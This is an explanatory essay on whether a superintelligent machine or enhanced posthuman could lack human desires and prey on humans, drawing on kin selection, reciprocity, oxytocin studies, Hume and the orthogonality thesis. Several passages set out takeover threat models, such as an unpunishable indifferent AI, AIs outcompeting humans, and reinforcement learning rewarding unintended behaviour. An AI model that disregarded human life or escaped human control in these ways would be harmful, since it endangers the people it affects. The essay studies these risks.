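# Could a superintelligent agent lack human desires and be indifferent to human life?

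## The argument and its terms

A superintelligent agent is a being that pursues goals and far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. It could be a machine, or a remote human descendant whose altered genes or implants make it far more capable than anyone alive today. The word posthuman covers both, since it means a being that descends from humans, or that humans make, and whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Fiction writers have long asked how such a being would treat ordinary people, and philosophers took up the question fairly recently.

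According to one argument, a superintelligent agent could lack human desires and be indifferent to human life. People seldom harm one another as freely as they could, partly because they have inherited desires that tie them to other people. They want to look after their children, have friends, be treated fairly and, to some extent, treat others fairly. An AI has no human ancestors to inherit these desires from, and an enhanced human might have lost them. If such a being were also far more powerful than humans, perhaps it would relate to them as a predator does to its prey.

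The machine version grew out of an idea of the British statistician I. J. Good. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, quotes Good's 1965 observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design a better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), summarizes Nick Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence* (2014). In that account, the explosion would produce a mind as far beyond human minds as human minds are beyond a mouse's, and there would be no special reason to expect it to share human goals, since its intelligence would have a different origin.

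Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* separates two common fears about enhanced humans, that becoming posthuman would degrade a person and that posthumans would threaten everybody else. The predator argument concerns the second fear. A posthuman could live an excellent life by its own standards and still be very dangerous to others.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

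1. Humans care for one another because of their natural desires, meaning desires that evolution has made nearly universal in humans, such as the desire to care for children.
2. A posthuman or artificial being would lack these desires.
3. Nothing else would give it concern for human life.
4. A being without that concern, and far stronger than humans, would harm them whenever harming them served its goals.

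It follows that a posthuman or artificial being far stronger than humans would prey on them.

Strictly, the conclusion depends only on the last three premises. The claim about human desires supports the claim that nothing else would supply the concern. If care in humans depends on inherited desire, and fails where the desire is missing, then intelligence probably does not produce care by itself. This support is limited, because concern for others could have sources that humans don't draw on, and even in humans it may depend on reasoning, habit, law and fear of punishment as well as inherited desire.

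The strength of the conclusion also depends on the word "would" in the second premise. Replacing it with "could" turns the conclusion from a prediction about what every such being will do into a claim that there is a risk. This weaker version is much easier to defend, and it may still be enough to worry about if a single being of this kind could do great damage.

### Where the argument comes from

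The oldest part of the argument comes from C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian apologist. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he imagined future rulers, the Conditioners, with enough control over breeding, education and psychology to decide what sort of people would come after them. They could give their subjects any conscience they liked, but they would need a standard for choosing one. Because they had already stepped outside the inherited values that Lewis called the Tao and thought he could find in nearly every civilisation, they would have only their impulses to guide them. Lewis allowed that some of these impulses might be kindly, but he saw no reason for the kindly ones to win once nobody ranked them above the others. He doubted that history contained one example of a man who had stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently.

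Lewis is an awkward precursor to the argument because he did not think that natural desires restrain anybody. He argued that instincts conflict, and that something other than instinct has to settle which one to obey. His Conditioners have a full set of human appetites but have lost the moral tradition.

The political theorist Larry Arnhart holds something close to the reverse. In *Darwinian Natural Right* (1998), he bases morality on about twenty desires that he finds in every human society, so he has to explain people who seem to lack the relevant ones. His main example is the psychopath, which is also the comparison the predator argument relies on most. In *Understanding Psychopaths and the Problem of Moral Strangers* (2010), he writes that psychopaths suffer from "an abnormal poverty of desire". He calls them "moral strangers" because they lack the social desires and moral emotions behind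 an ordinary conscience, which leaves other people nothing to appeal to. He concludes that psychopaths have no moral obligations and that a community can protect itself from them only by force and fear.

Evan Fales, in Internet Infidels' *Review of Darwinian Natural Right* (2002), reports the evolutionary half of the account, in which psychopaths are free-riders who can succeed by preying on others as long as most others cooperate honestly. Arnhart notes that many psychopaths never commit violent crimes and live by deceit and manipulation.

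Fales accepts much of this but objects to the part about obligation. He suggests that a psychopath can know that an act is wrong, and others can hold him responsible for it, even if he has no motive to refrain. The objection has some force, but it concerns blame and does not change the forecast, because a powerful agent that knows it is doing wrong and is unmoved is just as dangerous whether or not others can blame it.

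Two of Arnhart's critics, John Hare and Carson Holloway, raise a different objection. They say that if morality rests on moral sentiments, Arnhart can offer only coercion against those who lack them. He replies that his critics have no good alternative either, and that psychopaths show the "tragic limits" of moral persuasion. This reply is tolerable when applied to humans, because psychopaths are a small minority and none is stronger than everyone else together, so force and fear mostly work. A superintelligent agent might give humans no such advantage. Humans could then neither persuade nor coerce it, and this, more than anything about psychopaths themselves, makes Arnhart's comparison an argument about catastrophe.

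Hall applies the comparison to machines, writing that an AI without a conscience "would be a superhuman psychopath". By conscience he means both the moral equipment a mind starts with and an ethic it picks up from a culture. This definition combines what Arnhart and Lewis keep separate, and it is broader than the first premise, which mentions only desires. An AI that lacked every natural desire but had thoroughly absorbed a human ethic would have half a conscience on Hall's account, and he does not say how it would behave. Hall is optimistic overall and expects intelligent machines to see that honesty and cooperation benefit them in the long run.

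In his Claremont Review of Books review of *Our Posthuman Future*, Francis Fukuyama's book on how biotechnology might alter human nature, Arnhart comes close to saying that posthumans without natural desires would prey on humans. He asks what prevents a "Nietzschean Superman" from asserting his will to power over others if neither God nor nature sets standards of right and wrong. But this Superman is a person who has stopped believing in a standard, rather like one of Lewis's Conditioners, and he has not lost a desire. Arnhart himself thinks the natural moral sense survives such disbelief, and in *Human Nature is Here to Stay* (The New Atlantis, 2003) he denies that biotechnology is likely to remove the desires at all. He therefore rejects the second premise for enhanced humans, although he supplies the best-known comparison.

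The closest statement about machines is in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*: "A being lacking longings very similar to our own cannot be our friend." The reasoning is that sympathy requires longings of one's own, so an AI without them could not grasp why a human wants liberty or ice cream. This does not imply that the AI would prey on humans, since many beings are not our friends and do us no harm. The four premises are therefore a reconstruction, and their wording is not taken from any source.

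### Goals, and how an AI might get them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps achieve a final goal. When a father works overtime to pay for his daughter's schooling, earning the money is an instrumental goal, and her well-being is presumably a final one.

The distinction matters because instrumental concern and final concern can lead to the same behavior. A mine owner who cares only about output may still pay for a doctor, because sick miners dig less, but his workers are safe only for as long as he needs them. An AI that depended on humans for electricity and repairs might protect them for the same reason, and while it did, nobody could easily tell from its conduct whether human life was among its final goals. Some theorists add that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental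 goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, which is known as instrumental convergence.

Most of the older writing on the subject describes an AI whose goals a programmer writes by hand. Developers now instead create large language models by training an AI system to predict human text and then adjusting it through further training. This often includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward signal.

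Neither step fits the second premise neatly. Human text is full of parental love, friendship, resentment and fair dealing, so a system that learns to predict it learns a great deal about natural desires, whether or not it develops anything like them itself. Reinforcement learning can push the system in a different direction, because it strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, whether or not the designers intended that behavior. The fact that such a system did not evolve is therefore not enough to show that it lacks human desires, nor is the fact that it talks like a human enough to show that it has them.

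### Indifference, malice and predation

An agent is indifferent to human life if it gives human life no weight as a final goal, and malicious if it wants to harm humans for its own sake. A contractor who drains a marsh to build houses may kill as many frogs as someone who hates them, but he has nothing against the frogs. If he were offered an equally good site with no frogs on it, at a lower price, he would take it, and the frogs in the marsh would live. Someone who hated frogs would turn the offer down.

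Films about rebellious robots nearly always depict malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist quoted in The New Atlantis, finds this "silly". He argues that resentment at low status and the urge to overthrow the chief are emotions that humans evolved through tribal politics, and that a machine has no such past. Defenders of the predator argument should agree with him. If a being lacks the natural desires for friendship and fairness because it never evolved, it would lack spite for the same reason.

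This reasoning can also be turned against the argument, since an agent with none of our evolutionary inheritance would lack our aggression as well as our tenderness. *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the answer depends on whether the computer evolved by natural selection, a "brutally competitive process" that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. The comparison with psychopaths becomes misleading here, because a human psychopath has lost the tenderness but kept the appetites. Hall is still worried, because even if AIs do not acquire the baser instincts by evolution, their makers can program them in. He thinks it likely that corporations will build aggressive and selfish systems and that armies will give theirs equally disturbing motives. In any case, the fourth premise requires only that the agent have some goal that harming humans would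 serve, so the agent need not be aggressive.

An amoral predator is an agent that harms others when this serves its goals, without malice or moral restraint. Indifference is a matter of values rather than actions, so a superintelligent agent that is indifferent to human life would be a predator in this sense only if it had the means to harm humans and something to gain by it.

The predator analogy has limits. IEET's *How can we Prevent Transhumans’ Violent Behavior Toward Humans?*, an article about humans who have enhanced themselves, rejects the comparison to eagles and rabbits because an eagle, like a rabbit, occupies a small fixed niche. A transhuman's strength would probably lie in something other than overpowering people. The article concedes, however, that transhumans as far beyond us as we are beyond ants may not share values such as love and justice. The analogy also assumes dependence,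 since eagles need rabbits and free-riders need honest people to live off. A superintelligent agent might need nothing from humans, in which case it would have no reason to hunt them or to keep any alive.

### Possible, likely, dangerous

People who argue about this often conflate three questions: whether an indifferent superintelligent agent is possible, whether anyone is likely to make one, and whether it would be dangerous.

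The most abstract question is whether such an agent is possible. The orthogonality thesis, which answers only this question, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, there is no contradiction in an agent being highly intelligent and having no concern for humans, but a world full of kind superintelligences is also consistent with it.

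IBM's program Watson shows that ability can come without feeling, at least up to a point. In 2011 it beat the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its builders admitted that it had no emotions, so it neither feared losing nor took pride in the win. In *Watson's Mistakes* (2015), Arnhart wonders whether human-level intelligence might be different, since human minds care about what they are thinking and doing. If it does need emotional drives, they could come from an artificial body with something like a hormonal system, or from joining machines to human brains that keep their normal drives. The second premise would be false for a machine joined to a human brain in this way.

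How likely such beings are depends on who builds them and why. Arnhart argues that parents who pay for biotechnology to enhance a child do so out of parental care, and that it is hard to see why they would pay to have that desire removed from the child. Hall writes that building superhuman psychopaths would be imprudent, but that someone will almost certainly build one anyway, because most AI research ignores moral structure and much of the money comes from armies and companies. These forecasts are compatible, because enhanced humans would already have human desires, while someone would have to build them into a machine.

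Danger depends on power and conflict as well as motive. Watson was also indifferent to human life, but it harmed no one. People could also be harmed without being attacked. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* describes, and disputes, one such story, in which some people turn themselves into machines, the rest lose out in competition with them, and a few survivors live on in something like a zoo.

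In *Our Final Invention*, as Arnhart summarises it, James Barrat combines all three questions in one argument: there is no reason that a superintelligence will care about humans, humans will not be able to understand it, and so they will die out. The first step, like Petersen's "no special reason", is weaker than it sounds, because lacking a reason to expect that a being will care does not give us a reason to expect that it won't. For humans to die out, an indifferent superintelligence would also have to want something that humans are in the way of, and be able to get it.

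## How natural desires make humans care, and whether posthumans would keep them

The predator argument begins with the claim that humans care for one another because evolution gave them certain desires. Biologists have identified several conditions under which helping spreads, even though an animal that gives up food or safety for another has less left for itself and its offspring. Some of these conditions hold between two people but not between a person and a far stronger being, so each needs to be checked separately.

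The reason a desire evolved is different from what the person wants. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby wants the baby to be all right, and he probably isn't thinking about his genes. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks. Most men don't, because few people want reproductive success for its own sake. Desires can therefore outlive the conditions that produced them. If one of these conditions doesn't hold between humans and some new kind of being, natural selection would not give that being concern for humans, but a being that already had the concern could keep it.

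### Kin selection

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even at some cost to the animal, because the relatives often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition in 1964:

relatedness × benefit > cost

Benefit and cost here mean gains and losses in reproduction. Relatedness is roughly the chance that two individuals share a given gene because they both inherited it from the same recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 0 for people with no family connection.

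Suppose an act of help lowers the giver's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the receiver's by 3. For a sibling, 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for giving this help would spread. For a cousin, 1/8 × 3 is only 0.375, and the gene would die out. A gene for helping cousins would spread only if the receiver gained more than eight times what the giver lost, and a gene for helping strangers would never spread in this way, however much they gained.

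People help strangers, so kin selection can't fully explain human kindness. The desires it produced also extend beyond genetic relatives. Arnhart notes in his essay in The New Atlantis that adults want to care for adopted children as well as their blood relations.

A machine has no human relatives. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), concludes that kin selection would not make AIs tender toward people and would probably make them favor one another. He states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but the conclusion also follows from the correct version. If an AI's copies are identical to it, their relatedness is 1, so selection would favor any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Hendrycks adds that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat humans as humans treat cows. This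 is a good warning, but relatedness in Hamilton's sense is different from overall similarity. Humans and cows share much of their DNA, but the cows' survival would not help a gene for kindness to cows spread.

Enhanced humans start with more reason to care for unenhanced people, because they are related to them. Changing a few of a daughter's genes barely alters her relatedness to her parents. But relatedness halves with each generation. A great-great-grandchild has a relatedness of 1/16 to an ancestor, so help would have to benefit the recipient more than sixteen times as much as it set back the helper. Remote posthuman descendants would therefore have almost no reason of this kind to care for unenhanced people, much as people today have almost none to care for very distant cousins.

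### Reciprocity

Non-relatives can gain by helping each other if they expect to meet again. Suppose two neighbors can each help the other whenever they meet and, as before, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. Each stops helping for good once the other refuses. After every meeting, they have some chance, *w*, of meeting again.

If both keep helping, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 per meeting. The expected number of meetings, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the chance of meeting again, so each expects a total of 2/(1 − *w*). A neighbor who takes the help and gives none gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping is better when 2/(1 − *w*) is greater than 3, which means *w* must be greater than 1/3. If *w* is 1/2, the helper expects 4 and the cheat gets 3. If *w* is 1/4, the helper expects only about 2.7, so cheating is better.

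If a far stronger being replaces one of the neighbors, whether it gains by helping the human depends on how much the human's help is worth to it compared with what it gives up to help. If the human's help is worth 1.25 and the being still gives up 1, the chance of meeting again must be above 0.8. If the human's help is worth less than 1, no chance is high enough, since a probability can't exceed 1. A threat could have the same effect as a favor. If the human can do 3 worth of damage at each later meeting, the threshold returns to the original 1/3. If the human can neither return help nor retaliate, the stronger being only loses by helping.

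Hendrycks thinks humans would end up in this position. He writes that AIs about as capable as people might trade favors with them, but much more capable AIs would gain little from doing so. He compares this to how rarely humans cooperate with ravens. He allows that reciprocity can also come from habit or cultural expectation, without any calculation.

His conclusion is plausible but slightly too quick. The calculation depends on the ratio of what the being gives up to what it gains, and a very powerful being might give up very little by helping humans. If it loses 0.01 by keeping a human alive, then human help worth only 0.02 makes this worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again is above 1/2. But the loss includes whatever else the being could have done with the same land and energy. If it has better uses for them, the loss is larger than it looks.

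### Reputation, punishment and groups

Helping someone who never returns the favor can also benefit the helper if others are watching, because people are more willing to help those with a reputation for helping others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. For example, a shopkeeper who is kind to a beggar gets nothing from the beggar, but his customers may think better of him.

Reputation could protect humans who had nothing to offer a superintelligent agent, if other powerful agents thought badly of anyone who mistreated humans. But those agents would need some reason to care. Reputation protects someone only if some onlookers already care how they are treated. If none of the customers cared about beggars, the shopkeeper could kick this one without losing business.

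Punishment depends on someone being able to hurt the offender without suffering too much in return, and among humans someone nearly always can. Bostrom relies on this kind of protection in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, where he answers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who predicted that posthumans would consider ordinary people "fit for slavery or slaughter". He replies that any human group might come to think this about another, and that societies have laws and institutions to stop them. For example, the tallest 90 percent of the population don't band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, although they could. He also expects enhanced people to differ from one another by degrees and to overlap with the unenhanced, so they probably wouldn't split into two separate groups.

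This is a reasonable answer as long as the law can be enforced against everybody. Bostrom makes an exception for a being, or a small group, so capable that it could take over the planet. Nobody could punish such a being, so people would have to rely on what it wants. He writes that whoever creates one has a duty to ensure that it is "free from psychopathic tendencies" and has humane inclinations.

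Some biologists think that selection also acts on whole groups. Darwin suggested that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Hendrycks does not find this reassuring, because selection between groups favors kindness toward members and viciousness toward outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. A mixed group of humans and AIs would also have to outcompete a group of AIs without humans, which it could do only if the humans contributed something.

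### The biology of attachment

Kinship and repayment explain why caring desires spread, but not what happens in an animal that cares. Researchers have studied this mostly in rodents, and much of their work concerns oxytocin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. They often study the prairie vole, one of the few mammals whose mates form long-term attachments. In the usual test, a vole chooses between its partner and a stranger of the opposite sex.

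*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review article, describes the classic experiments. Researchers removed the ovaries of female voles and infused the hormone oxytocin into a fluid-filled cavity in their brains. The females came to prefer a partner male to an unfamiliar one. When they also infused a drug that blocks oxytocin, no preference formed. In other females, researchers increased the number of oxytocin receptors (the molecules on cells that respond to the hormone) in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. These females were more affectionate toward their partners and took more care of strangers' pups. In males, blocking a receptor for a related hormone, vasopressin, before mating could prevent both attachment to a partner and aggression toward unfamiliar voles.

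Prairie voles can bond without a working oxytocin receptor, although these earlier experiments had suggested that they needed oxytocin signaling to do so. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on single-cell embryos to breed three separate lines of voles that lacked a working receptor. Males and females from these lines still preferred their mates to strangers in several versions of the test. The pairs had lived together for a week beforehand, according to the review *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*. The mutant mothers gave birth to healthy pups and looked after them. Their nursing was only partly intact, but they nursed many of the pups to weaning.

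The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. A drug blocks the receptor suddenly in an adult brain, while an animal that never had the receptor may have developed another way of forming bonds. Losing the receptor also seems to affect social behavior and brain activity even when the bond survives. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, researchers recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens through an optical fiber while voles met each other. Females without the receptor were less friendly when they first investigated a strange male, and the region was less active, but their affection for their partners still grew. Males without it were friendlier than usual to strange females.

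In mice, however, oxytocin helps females switch from avoiding pups to being attracted to them, according to Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024) in *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell are necessary for the onset of maternal behavior*. Mouse mothers that lack the oxytocin receptor, even if only in the forebrain, abandon their first litters.

Researchers can also speed up the onset of care in mice. Virgin females at first ignore the distress calls of pups that have strayed from the nest, but many start to retrieve pups after living with an experienced mother. *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* describes a test in which researchers gave two groups of virgins a light-activated form of oxytocin, in a part of the brain that processes sound, and switched on the light for only one group. Within twelve hours of moving in with a mother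 and her pups, that group began retrieving pups more than the other. *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour* reports that experienced mothers herded the virgins living with them into the nest and retrieved pups in front of them. Watching a mother retrieve pups activated the virgins' oxytocin-producing cells and made them more likely to care for the pups.

The experiments on voles and mice suggest that care comes from several overlapping mechanisms, which develop in a particular kind of body and partly through experience. When one of these mechanisms fails, a species might keep its attachments, as the voles did, or lose some of them, as the mice did. These results can't be applied directly to human love.

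Parental attachment is also the only source of care discussed here that doesn't require the parties to be similarly strong. A newborn can't repay or punish anyone, but its parents look after it anyway. A posthuman who kept this disposition might respond to the distress of ordinary people, though perhaps as an adult responds to a toddler or an owner to a dog. A machine has no hormones or nursing instinct, but its makers might try to copy what these do.

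However, this sort of care is selective. The attached vole prefers its own partner, and the vasopressin experiments suggest that its attachment and its hostility to strangers have a common basis. A being with parental love could be devoted to its own young and still do terrible things to the young of others.

### Hume on creatures who cannot resist

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume considered what people would owe to creatures much weaker than themselves. By justice he meant mainly the rules of property and fair dealing, and he argued that people have these rules only because they are useful. He thought people would never have conceived of property if nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, and wouldn't need it if they cared for all others as much as for themselves. He also held that people may seize whatever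 will save them after a shipwreck.

Hume then imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be "bound, by the laws of humanity" to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice. They would own things only by our permission and have to give up at once whatever we wanted. In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier takes him to be restricting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape its rules. The weak creatures can obey and resent their position, but they are not parties to the rules and do not benefit from them.

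If a superintelligent agent existed, humans would be the weak creatures. Justice in Hume's sense would not protect them, for much the same reason that reciprocity would not. They would still have the claim to gentle treatment, but Hume writes that the stronger side's "compassion and kindness" would be the only check on its will, and a being without compassion would not be restrained by it. He also imagines a person who needs nobody else to survive or reproduce and who loves only himself. Such a person would always put himself first, since he has no "ties, either of nature or of interest" to any other being. A self-sufficient machine without natural desires would fit this description rather well.

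One of Hume's own historical examples makes his claim about humanity less reassuring. He writes that Europeans believed themselves so superior to the indigenous peoples of the Americas that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in their treatment of them. These Europeans had families and friends, and no technology had removed any of their natural desires. So beings who keep every human desire can still behave like predators toward people they consider far beneath them.

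He also describes men who deny women all property and who, when united, are physically strong enough to maintain this tyranny. Yet he says women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and gain a share in the rights of society. Weakness is therefore less dangerous when the strong are divided and some of them have reasons to side with the weak. Humans might likewise be able to win allies among many posthumans with different loyalties, but they could not do this against a single dominant agent.

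### Would enhanced humans keep their desires?

Arnhart expects enhanced humans to keep their natural desires, and he lists twenty of these desires in The New Atlantis. Parental care, familial bonding, friendship, sexual mating and justice as reciprocity tie people to one another. Health, beauty, sexual identity and a complete life are about living well. He also lists speech, practical habituation, practical reasoning, practical arts, aesthetic pleasure, and religious and intellectual understanding. The rest are war, wealth, social ranking and political rule.

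He gives two reasons to expect all these desires to last, one about technique and one about motive. The first is that complex traits depend on many genes, chance events in development and each person's life history, so nobody can adjust them precisely without side effects. As an example, he cites the psychologist Robert Plomin, who announced in 1998 that a gene on chromosome 6 accounted for about 2 percent of the difference between children with high IQ scores and a lower-scoring group. Plomin retracted the finding in 2002 after failing to replicate it.

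Arnhart argues that people use technology to get what they already want, extending his point about parents who enhance a child out of parental care. He observes that even enthusiasts for redesigning humans assume this. Lee Silver and Gregory Stock both predict that people will transform human nature, and expect ordinary parental wishes to guide the changes.

Fukuyama is less confident. As Arnhart quotes him, he admits that nobody can yet modify human nature significantly and perhaps nobody ever will, but he thinks genetic engineering might make it possible within a hundred years. If people then moved beyond their moral sense, as Nietzsche predicted, the result might be something most of them would not want. Fukuyama also distrusts lists of natural desires, which he finds either too general or too specific to be universal. He bases human dignity on a range of traits, including reason, language,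 moral choice and emotion. Arnhart replies that this range looks much like his own list, and that their real disagreement is about whether biotechnology can change the desires on it.

Gene editing has since weakened part of the technical argument Arnhart made in 2003. Berendzen's team removed a receptor that earlier experiments had tied to social bonding from three separate lines of voles. But the voles still bonded, as one would expect if Arnhart is right that deep desires don't depend on a single gene. The mice that abandoned their litters are evidence against him, because losing one receptor was enough to disrupt their parental care.

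Arnhart's argument about motive has a larger gap. It shows that people would rarely want to remove their own natural desires or their children's, but it doesn't rule out that some people would want to remove someone else's. His list of natural desires includes war and political rule, and a ruler moved by those desires might want soldiers who feel no pity. Lewis had much the same worry when he imagined rulers who choose their subjects' consciences. And if Arnhart is right that the desires will last, posthumans will also keep the desires for war and rank, with far better means of satisfying them.

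In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that exploring posthuman values need not mean giving up what people now care about. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking. By this standard, people may already value things they can't yet appreciate because they lack the necessary capacities. Someone who has never heard music might value string quartets in this way. Bostrom concludes that "posthuman values can be our current values".

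Bostrom argues only about what is possible, in answer to the objection that wanting to become posthuman betrays human values. He doesn't predict what posthumans will want. A posthuman could have many admirable values that humans would endorse on reflection and still not care much what happened to humans.

### Competition among posthumans

Posthumans could also lose their natural desires without anyone choosing to remove them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom discusses uploads, minds copied into a computer by scanning a brain in detail and recreating its workings in software. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. Some would specialize, buy mental skills they once exercised themselves, and work without rest. Others would keep spending time on love, friendship, parenting, jokes and sport. Bostrom calls beings with these human-like interests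 "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. If leisure and affection put them at a disadvantage, other uploads would gradually outcompete them.

A small difference in how fast uploads multiply would be enough to change what most of them care about. Suppose one upload in a million cares only about spreading copies of itself, and its kind multiplies 10 percent faster than everyone else in each round of copying. After about 145 rounds, its kind would be as numerous as all the others together. That would take some 3,600 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than three years if a round took a week. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could, so no one would have to engineer the first such upload.

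This is a better objection to Arnhart than anything Fukuyama offers. Even if every parent hoped that parental love would survive, the population could still come to consist mostly of beings without it. Bostrom does not claim that this will happen. He wants to undermine the assumption that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, and he says there is no strong reason to expect future conditions to favor either kind of being. He adds that the eudaemonic agents could lose either by running out of resources and dying, or by living on undisturbed while their share of the population and its wealth shrank.

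Competition might also preserve some natural desires. Posthumans of similar strength would benefit from treating each other fairly, for the same reasons neighbors do, so selection could preserve a sense of fairness toward equals. Tenderness toward the weak brings no such benefit unless the weak are one's own offspring, and copies that start life as adults would not need parents. Tenderness might therefore be among the first desires to disappear, even though it is the one most useful to ordinary humans.

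As a remedy, Bostrom proposes changing which traits succeed, for instance by taxing the ruthless kinds of mind and subsidizing the others. He argues that this could work only under a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, because otherwise any region that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind regions that did not. That is a demanding condition, and because no one could punish such a power, its own inclinations would matter a great deal.

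### Why a machine is a different case

Neither of Arnhart's arguments applies to a machine, which starts without natural desires. A new machine has no ancient set of interacting genes to make its desires hard to change, and the desires behind the project belong to its makers. Engineers may build a system that trades shares because they love their children and want money for them, but that doesn't make the system love anyone.

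Machines might still acquire desires through a selection process of their own. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and spread better than others, and successors resemble their predecessors. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three, and that they will tend to become selfish as a result.

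In *the selfish machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Animal breeders, for example, select among variants, but they can select for docility. AI development resembles breeding more than natural evolution because engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, borrow improvements from rival systems, and replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, the competition could favor dominance and selfishness.

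Their reply weakens the forecast that machines will become selfish, but it doesn't explain what would make them care about people. Breeding for docility makes a bull easier to handle, but the bull need not care about the farmer, and it is safe partly because it is fenced in. People would want more than docility from an agent they couldn't contain.

Today's language models complicate the contrast a little, because they inherit nothing biologically but do learn from human writing. An upload would complicate it much more, because it would run on a computer like any other program but start with the loves and grudges the person had when scanned.

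## How goals can be separated from intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have "more or less any final goal". Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. The thesis implies that nobody should count on a machine with no inherited desires coming to care about humans simply by becoming intelligent enough, as some people hope.

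Bostrom deliberately chooses odd examples of final goals, such as an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to make as many paperclips as it can. He thinks people find such minds hard to believe in because they have only met human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, its offspring and its reputation, whereas an AI need not care about any of these.

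### A narrow sense of intelligence

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He illustrates this narrow definition with a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on whether Parfit was right, because the man could still be an excellent planner, for instance by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

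*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that this narrow sense of intelligence is a choice. Intelligence could also include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing, and an agent with that ability might question the goals its makers gave it. Under that definition, the thesis would be much less plausible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, replies that a definition doesn't change what an agent can do. An agent able to surround a star with machinery to collect its energy would be just as powerful even if philosophers refused to call it intelligent. This reply is enough for the predator argument, which is about what a being could do to people, but it doesn't settle whether planning well and judging goals well depend on the same abilities.

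Bostrom says "more or less" because he accepts some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to an agent's decisions before it counts as that agent's goal. An intelligent agent that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that he dropped the word from the matching passage of his book *Superintelligence*, and argues that the constraints rule out so many combinations of intelligence and goals that, strictly speaking, they make the thesis false. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but none of the constraints rules out a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans. Making paperclips while ignoring people is a simple goal that doesn't concern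 the agent's own intelligence.

### Hume on reason and ends

Long before the idea had its name, Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act, in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will* of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He gives the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone so that he can pay what he owes. The merchant uses arithmetic to find the amount, but his wish to pay doesn't come from the arithmetic. On this view, people use reason to discover what causes what, but they care about the effects only because of some desire.

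Hume argues that reason can correct a desire only when the desire rests on a mistake. A man who wants a fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't, and he will give up a plan when he learns that it won't work. If he has made no mistake, his desire is not contrary to reason. This is why Hume says it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. He adds that it would be equally consistent with reason to accept his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease.

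Hume also explains why people find it hard to believe that desire is separate from reason. Some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and his examples include benevolence and kindness to children. A mother who saves money for her daughter probably feels that she is being sensible. Someone who expects a very rational machine to be kind may be making the same mistake, because kindness and good sense go together in most people.

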